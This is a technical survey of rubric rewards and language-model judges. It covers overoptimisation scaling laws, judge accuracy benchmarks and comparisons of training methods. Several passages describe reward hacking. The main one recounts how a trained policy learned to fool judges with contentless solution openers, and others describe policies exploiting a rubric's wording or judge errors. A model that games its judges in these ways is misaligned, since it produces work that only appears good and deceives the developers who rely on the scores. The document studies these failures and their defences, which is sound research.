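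Because most answers have no fixed length, a policy can satisfy more criteria by writing more, and brevity may suffer if the criteria don't mention it. Some attributes conflict even when the length stays the same. For example, changing one word in a letter can make it more reassuring but less accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies: keeping the unnamed attributes at their starting levels and revising the reward as the agent works. In the table, an extra word of explanation is initially worth twice as much as an extra word of follow-up, so rewarding explanation alone does no harm until the two parts are equally long. A developer who reads the letters at that point can stop training or add a criterion. Revision works only if the policy changes slowly enough for people to notice and does not degrade unnamed attributes for no gain.

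### The stated goal as evidence

Instead of asking people to write complete rewards, an agent could allow for their omissions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(k × V).

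Here V is the average intended value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those situations, and k is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer's map contained dirt, grass and a target, but no lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it lead to the same route on that map, so the omission of lava from the reward doesn't show whether the designer wants it avoided. A robot that took the reward literally on a new map often drove through lava. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards, and planned for the worst of them, entered lava less often. This advantage shrank when the stated reward depended on a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava.

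The same reasoning applies to a missing criterion. Suppose a doctor writes a rubric after reading ten draft letters, none of which promises that the patient doesn't have cancer. A doctor who objects to such promises would probably write the same rubric as one who doesn't, so the lack of a criterion against them is no evidence either way. If five of the drafts had contained the promise, the omission would suggest that the doctor doesn't object. For example, if doctors who object leave out the criterion 10% of the time and doctors who don't object leave it out 90% of the time, the omission lowers the probability that this doctor objects from 50% to 10%.

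To use this method with rubrics, a developer would have to know which answers the rubric's writer had in mind and list the things the writer might have wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation of the intended one. They considered only weighted sums of features, a small set compared with everything a doctor might want from a letter. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. In a writing task, a cautious grader might similarly mark down a good answer because it took an approach the doctor hadn't considered.

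Shan and Shao apply a similar idea to rubrics directly. In their account, a prompt x is compatible with many sets of criteria, some more probable than others, and a typical rubric is a single draw or best guess from this distribution (a "point estimate"). The ideal reward would average over the alternatives:

r(x, y) = average, over plausible rubrics R for x, of the score of answer y under R.

Gaming then resembles overfitting. In linguistic reward hacking, the policy learns the quirks of one rubric's wording, much as an overfitted model learns the quirks of its training data. If seven out of ten plausible rubrics for the patient's letter penalise a false promise, averaging over the rubrics applies the penalty at 70% of its strength, whereas a single rubric drawn at random has a 30% chance of omitting it. Randomly dropping criteria during training is a cruder way to vary the rubric. Neither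 method helps with a fault that no plausible rubric penalises.

Shan and Shao caution that most of the systems they survey do not perform exact Bayesian updating, because they lack the explicit prior, the rule for how observations change it, and the calibrated uncertainty that it requires. They list the benefit of averaging over rubrics as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

They also propose a measure of "semantic drift", a change in what a criterion means in practice as training proceeds. A developer would score a fixed set of answers on the criterion at the start and again later, and calculate

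drift = 1 − correlation between the two sets of scores.

Rescoring a fixed set of answers can detect a change in the judge. But if the judge stays the same, those scores will too, apart from random variation, no matter how thoroughly the policy has learned to exploit the criterion. To detect that exploitation, developers need to check new answers from the policy.

### Rise and decline under a learned reward

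In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy is trained harder against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the small models and tracked how the large model scored the policies' answers.

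They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in quality under reinforcement learning followed

gain = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The gain rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. It reaches zero at exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. In the best-of-n method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gain followed d × (a − b × d) instead.

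Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. To keep the policy near its starting point, many developers subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

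Simple random error can't explain the decline in quality, which requires another kind of error, such as errors that become worse among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that the training reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers for higher reward would then still raise quality, on average by half as much as the reward.

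The rise and decline also appear with other training methods and in newer work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and derived a new law that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. All three papers study rewards or preferences learned from comparisons, so their constants can't be applied to a rubric.

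### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which reward errors do the most damage. It starts from the standard result that, under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 0.5. Mistakes about which answers are best therefore affect most of what the policy writes, while misjudging a poor answer matters little because the policy will rarely write it.

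They formalize this by expressing an answer's true quality as its rank, from 0 to 1, among the starting policy's answers. They assume that the training reward only reshuffles these ranks. How far the policy moves then depends only on β, while its win rate (how often its answer beats one from the starting policy) depends on where in the ranking the reshuffling occurs. The table below applies their formula to three rewards. The first ranks all answers correctly, the second reverses the order of the worse half, and the third reverses the better half.

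| Penalty strength β | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

As β decreases, allowing stronger optimisation, errors in the worse half soon stop mattering. With errors in the better half, the win rate rises and then falls back towards its initial 50%, much like the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

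The assumption of a pure reshuffle doesn't fit rubrics well. It requires that two answers get the same reward exactly when they are equal in quality. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria produces a limited number of scores, and good answers often tie, as letters A and B did. A rubric that omits a criterion can also give a safe answer and a dangerous one the same score.

Zhang and colleagues' method aims to break ties between strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The system uses this rubric to score a pool of answers from other models, then asks GPT-4.1 to revise the criteria to distinguish between the top two. It can then repeat the process with the new rubric. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging, among others, and the scores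 became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The researchers also tested the policies on HealthBench and on PRBench-Finance, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics for financial questions. "Ordinary" answers below came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "strong" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied pool came from 16 leading models.

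| Rubric used in training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One ordinary pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four strong, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

On health questions, a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices between the starting policy's own answers produced a win rate of 26.8%. This was higher than the win rate from a rubric written from the prompt alone, but lower than the win rate from the repeatedly revised rubrics.

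In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark scores. Policies trained on rubrics revised with four strong, varied pairs also declined, but much later.

The researchers also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, counting ties as errors. On pairs of good answers, agreement rose from 40.3% for the initial rubric to 42.2% after revision with an ordinary pair and 45.8% after revision with a strong pair. On pairs of weaker answers, revision with the ordinary pair helped slightly more. Revision with the strong pair also produced the better policy, which supports the claim that accuracy among the best answers matters most. The comparison between the last two rubrics supports it less, because adding varied answers improved the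 policy even though agreement on good answers fell from 49.2% to 47.9%.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the effect of the revisions. As a result, the win rates partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark gains are better evidence of real improvement because experts wrote the benchmarks' criteria.

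### Predicting when gaming begins

None of these theorems gives the number of training steps before gaming appears. Skalse and colleagues prove that harmful policy changes exist, but they don't estimate how likely training is to make them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where optimisation ends up, and their measure of time has no fixed relation to GRPO steps.

Whether training reinforces an exploit depends largely on how often the starting policy produces it, which the theorems don't account for. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 health prompts, or 80,000 answers per pass through the data. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 80 times in that pass, and GRPO could reinforce it whenever it scored well. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear at all.

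Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they estimated its constants from runs in which they could measure true quality. The same KL divergence also corresponded to very different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so a curve fitted to one method doesn't show when quality will start to fall under the other.

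## Tests of judges on fixed answers

Researchers can measure a judge's errors before using it in training. They collect finished answers, have people decide which criteria each answer meets, and count how often the judge agrees with them. No policy is trained on the scores, so the answers don't change in response to the judge's mistakes.

### Accuracy on a single criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test built from 2,458 such decisions. Each one pairs a criterion with either a model's research report (about 7,100 tokens, or word pieces, on average) or the full record of a coding session (about 49,400). Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% and rechecked the rest. Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous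 or impossible to check, such as a demand for "most up-to-date" information with no date given. RuVerBench therefore measures judge error on criteria with a fairly settled meaning.

Each score below is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that always answers "met" scores 50%.

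| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges perform almost as well as the human annotators, although the comparison slightly favours the humans because a mistake that both groups made counts as a correct label. Smaller judges, which developers may prefer in training because they cost less to run, do much worse on the long coding records.

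Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge that credits 99% of met criteria and rejects 81% of unmet ones scores 90%, and so does a judge that credits 81% and rejects 99%. In training, the first would reward missing work about one time in five, while the second would withhold credit for completed work about as often.

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' mistakes and found two common patterns. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions to protect secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The criterion is that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met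 because the assistant protected the key.

The three leading judges mostly made different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. Developers who check a training judge with a reference judge from another company should therefore catch many of the training judge's errors.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower accuracy on instructions given to chatbots. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones, barely above chance. The researchers kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed, so these figures don't estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use. The hard cases are those on which the four still disagreed after a second look. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then settled the labels, and o3 got the highest score on the hard cases (84.8%). People who checked a sample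 of 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of them.

Student exams provide labels that don't depend on language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini 3 Flash apply a rubric to university chemistry answers that teachers had already graded. It matched 78.0% of the teachers' 819 decisions, and 80.7% with five graded examples. Other researchers had already trained a much smaller and older language model specifically on these exams, and it reached 86.8%.

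Error rates of this size can change a benchmark score considerably. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to grade the same research reports against 931 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's research system an average of 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77, though both judges ranked the three systems they graded in the same order. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o judged that one model's answers met 80% of the criteria, while GPT-5.1 put the figure at 55% for the same answers.

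### Physicians as the yardstick

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on whether individual answers meet specific criteria, so researchers can compare its model grader with physicians. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sampled 1,000 of these cases, excluding those on which the physicians were evenly split. They tested a panel of five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

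With HealthBench's official grading prompt, the panel's agreement with the physicians' majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.619, the lowest of the six versions Han and Kim tried. Macro F1 averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for a perfect match. Their own prompt with the original rubric scored about 0.06 higher.

These scores fall short of 1 partly because of judge error and partly because physicians disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. If a typical physician scored 0.65 (an invented figure) against a majority of colleagues, a grader at 0.62 would be nearly as reliable as a physician.

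*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts on HealthBench data better than chance from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answers. This suggests that wording matters, but the paper doesn't claim that the wording caused the verdicts. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable this way, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

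Judges may disagree about a criterion because its wording is ambiguous, in which case rewriting it might help. Han and Kim tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses that the judges disagreed on most often and, for comparison, an equal number of other clauses. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha), while rewriting the others had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved.

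If a developer edits a rubric until several judges agree, the judges may be agreeing on a reading that the rubric's author didn't intend. Only the author, or people who know what the author wanted, can check this.

### The wording, order and format of the judge's prompt

A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a strict version, which required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding sessions, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to prompts, but Kimi was the strongest of the six judges they compared. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong judge will be stable across prompts, or that a prompt that helps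 one judge will help another.

Those two prompts asked for different standards. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) changed only the phrasing, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?". Judges can also contradict themselves when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers ran each version twice and subtracted this random variation. Across 880 items and 25 judges, rewording made judges less consistent on all four tasks, but the effect passed the researchers' threshold for practical importance on only two. Judges were least consistent when rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, where the effect was about three times the next largest. This favours yes-or-no criteria over overall ratings, although the tasks also differed in subject.

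Such tests can also have faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which the better answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored perfectly. One of its prompts also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

Smaller experiments point the same way:

- **Equivalent prompts:** *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, running each 20 times. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt.
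- **Output format:** In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction reduced one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, differed for another judge grading another model's work.
- **Order and labels:** *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted with the order of the score descriptions, the labels for the scores, and the reference answer in the prompt. It recommends listing the highest score first, or using letters or Roman numerals as labels.
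- **Fixed specifications:** *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics for GPT-4o-mini. Scores moved more when the judge worked directly from the rubric's text than when the researchers first converted the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

Only some of this instability would affect training. If a new prompt makes a judge stricter by the same amount on every answer, GRPO's advantages stay the same. A prompt affects training when it changes which answers in a group score highest.

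Developers also have to decide whether to ask a judge about each criterion separately, which costs more, or about the whole rubric at once. On coding sessions, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested was less accurate when grading four or five criteria in one call, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the full list. Their benchmark exaggerates this difference because they chose its cases from criteria that judges had disagreed on when grading the full list. On the chemistry exams, where answers average about 120 words, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a difference of less than one point for both judges it tested. Separate calls seem most worthwhile when the evidence is scattered through a long record.

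The evidence on asking the judge to reason before its verdict is also mixed. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 6.7 and 8.4 points for the two judges that Pan and colleagues tested with separate calls. HealthBench's official prompt also requires an explanation first, but it did worst in Han and Kim's comparison, possibly because the prompts differed in other ways.

### Changing the principle

A judge that applies a stated standard should change its scores when the standard changes. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. They used 50 to build a benchmark called RABench and the other 150 to train a new judge.

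For each pairing of a principle and a prompt in RABench, ten language models wrote answers intended to follow the principle. Four leading models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted an order that most of the four models supported. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order.

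Yu and colleagues trained the new judge, RewardAnything-8B, from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers in one call, reasons about them, and returns scores and a ranking. They trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 ranked lists, which language models had labelled without human checks. Agreement with the labels determined 85% of its reward and correct formatting the other 15%. Swapping two answers of very different quality reduced the reward more than swapping two of similar quality.

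The researchers also used RM-Bench, an existing benchmark in which a judge should always prefer the correct answer. Its hard comparisons pair a short, correct answer with a long, well-formatted, incorrect one. The first three models in the table are ordinary reward models trained on preference comparisons.

| Model | RABench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 89.3% | 52.6% |
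| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 71.4% | 87.4% | 52.8% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 64.8% | 90.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 80.4% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | 89.4% | 84.4% |

On RABench, RewardAnything-8B scored more than ten points higher than the model it was trained from and nearly matched GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four models that produced the benchmark's labels, so their scores partly measure agreement with themselves. RewardAnything-8B was also trained on labels from a similar procedure.

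RABench doesn't isolate the effect of the principle, because each principle has its own set of answers. A judge could do well without using the principle, by recognising generally better writing. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, their judge scored 67.4%, compared with 81.9% with them. That 14.5-point difference is a better estimate of what the judge gains from the principle than the margin by which it beats chance. The judge scored 62.3% when trained on the same data by imitation instead of GRPO, and 73.9% when it skipped the reasoning step at test time.

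For a more direct test, the researchers kept RM-Bench's hard answers fixed and rewrote the principle. The judge chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6% of the time when told to use length only to break ties. Accuracy was notably lower under a principle that gave length and correctness equal importance. Telling the judge to prefer "accurate and detailed" answers could result in lower accuracy than telling it only that good responses are preferred.

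Yu and colleagues conclude that a principle should state its priorities, since listing several aims leaves the judge to balance them. The advice is sensible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Every principle was tested against the same answer key, in which the short, correct answer was always right, so a judge that followed an instruction to value length would lose points. The most successful wording also stated that a correct, concise answer beats an incorrect, detailed one, which told the judge what the key was. The experiment would have needed a separate answer key for each principle to distinguish judges that followed the principle from judges that were confused by it.

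They also used the judge as a source of reward, training Qwen3-8B with one principle and 2,000 prompts to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. The resulting policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than both the original model and a policy trained with the Skywork reward model. It kept a high refusal rate on harmful requests and gave more constructive replies. GPT-4.1 also preferred its general writing, but that judgment isn't independent because GPT-4.1 had helped label RABench.

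### Length and other preferences

The three ordinary reward models lose 35 to 41 points between RM-Bench's easy and hard comparisons, which indicates a strong bias toward long, formatted answers. RewardAnything-8B loses 5 points when given a principle that puts accuracy ahead of presentation. Yu and colleagues also gave this principle to other models, but they copied some results from earlier papers, so the models in the table did not all have the same instructions. Qwen3-8B loses only 2 points without RewardAnything's extra training. Much of the resistance to length may therefore come from using a language model that can read a principle and reason about it.

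People also prefer longer answers. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used for one of their tasks, the longer answer won about 70% of usable comparisons. Longer answers may often be better, but a reward model trained on such votes can't easily separate length from quality.

Judges can also fail to detect excessive length even when a criterion covers it. Rao and Callison-Burch created 100 artificial chatbot conversations that deliberately combined conflicting qualities, such as an answer that sounds natural but is factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. With such a judge, adding "the answer is not too long" to a rubric would do little to prevent padding. Gemini's scores were also lenient overall, averaging 0.17 above the reference labels.

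Even a judge without these errors wouldn't remove the advantage that longer answers have under a rubric with many presence-based criteria.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) lists two other preferences that earlier researchers had found in judges. Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears, and self-enhancement bias means favouring the judge's own writing. Position bias affects judges that compare answers side by side. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work covering twelve judges and more than 100,000 evaluations, which found that this bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. A policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so Xu and colleagues' method of judging each pair in both orders is a useful precaution.

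### An exploit that training found

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a more serious weakness when one of their runs training a policy on questions with known answers collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then replied "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that might introduce a solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

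The researchers then gave ten such contentless answers to various judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on a set of general questions, first as an average over the ten answers and then for the answer it accepted most often.

| Judge | Average false positives | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
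| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low rates for o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet don't hold for every set of questions. On another set, o1 accepted one of the ten answers 10.8% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor majority voting was a reliable defence. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

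To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the combined data. The new judges rejected the ten test answers almost every time, even though none of those answers were among the fragments. The larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller judge agreed closely with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become stricter about all answers.

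An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the original weakness. If one test answer in 1,000 were just an empty opening, a judge that always accepted such answers would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Training against that judge can make such answers nearly all of the policy's output. Researchers can now test for this exploit, but a policy trained against the repaired judge might find another.

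Even an accurately measured error rate doesn't determine how much a policy can gain from the errors. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 10% of letters that fail to ask the patient to have a second scan, and the policy writes a group of eight such letters. If the errors are random, at least one letter will receive undeserved credit in 57% of groups, but the credited letters will have nothing in common for the policy to learn. If the judge instead credits every letter that contains "we will keep an eye on this", GRPO will reinforce that sentence whenever it appears. This judge would have the same 10% error rate if one test letter in ten contained the sentence.

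## Training comparisons: rubric rewards against other rewards

The evidence that rubric rewards work depends on who or what measured the gain. Suppose a judge gives credit to every letter containing "we will keep an eye on this". Training with that judge rewards the phrase, and if researchers also use the same judge to test the finished policy, overuse of the phrase can look like progress.

A second judge that uses the same rubric solves only part of the problem, because it also misses whatever the rubric omits. A test with fixed answers, such as multiple choice, is harder to game because the score depends only on the chosen option, not on how the policy words its reasoning. People who compare two answers without knowing which policy wrote them can penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a policy writes good letters, and people often favour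 longer answers.

A policy that beats its own starting model has benefited from training, but another reward might have helped it just as much. To find out whether the rubric reward helped more, researchers have to compare policies trained from the same model, on the same prompts and with the same algorithm, changing only the reward.

### Rubrics against a direct rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained matched policies from Qwen2.5-7B, some on their medical prompts and others on their science prompts. They used GRPO for 300 steps with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge.

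Two of the rewards used no rubric. In one, the judge read the question and the answer and gave a rating from 1 to 10. In the other, it also saw a reference answer. A third reward applied the same four general criteria, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, to every prompt. The last two used a rubric written for each prompt. One used separate verdicts on each criterion with fixed weights, and the other used one overall rating.

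The prompt-specific rubric with one overall rating did best. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues report that it beat the direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a hypothetical score of 35% to about 37.5%. The four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, so dividing a grade into criteria doesn't help much unless the criteria fit the question.

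GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded HealthBench. All the policies were trained against this judge, so familiarity with it alone favours none of them. But the rubric-trained policies were trained to satisfy lists of criteria as GPT-4o-mini reads them, and HealthBench scores answers the same way. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but more convincing, because it depends on an answer key. The researchers averaged ten runs with the options shuffled and used a language model only when a script couldn't find the chosen option.

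The rubrics also gave the judge information it lacked when rating directly, because a stronger model had written them from reference answers. A second experiment helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the information. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
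| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points over a direct rating, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so most of the improvement didn't require a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly surpassed the rating against a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. They also report both 35.9% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

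The physicians' rubrics partly test whether the gains come from matching the test's style. Physicians also wrote the test criteria, so if style matching explained the gains, the policy trained on physicians' rubrics should have scored highest. Instead, it scored slightly below the policy trained on model-written rubrics.

Removing the pitfall criteria from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. An average score is also a weak test of pitfalls, which often concern rare but serious errors.

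The advantage over a direct rating depended on the training judge. It was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini and only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on the same two sets of prompts with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Simply averaging the judges did no better than using the best one. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, the trained model scored higher on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond than it did with any individual judge.

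### Checklists against reward models

A direct rating is a fairly weak baseline. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with reward models trained on human preferences. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the rubrics, which are 130,000 checklists of yes-or-no requirements for individual instructions.

The same model scored each answer on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as the number of commas, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy to favour the better answer in each pair. When they trained the matched policies, the better answer was chosen by one of two reward models or by the same 72-billion-parameter judge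 without a checklist.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5% | 78.1% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Judge rating four fixed qualities | 69.1% | 80.0% | 47.9% | 38.7% |
| Judge giving an overall score | 68.9% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
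| Judge with a checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% | 48.4% | 37.1% |

IFEval uses programs to check precise instructions, and its figures are the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction under a strict check. Language models grade the responses on the other three benchmarks. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures are win rates against another model, adjusted for style and length respectively.

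The checklist was the only reward to improve on the starting model in all five of the paper's benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On IFEval, the gain was only 0.1 points under the strict check, and the researchers attribute small differences on this benchmark to noise. The gain was 2.3 points under a looser check that tolerates minor formatting slips. The other rewards had a clearer effect on IFEval. They made the policy worse at following precise instructions, lowering its strict score by 2.3 to 4.5 points.

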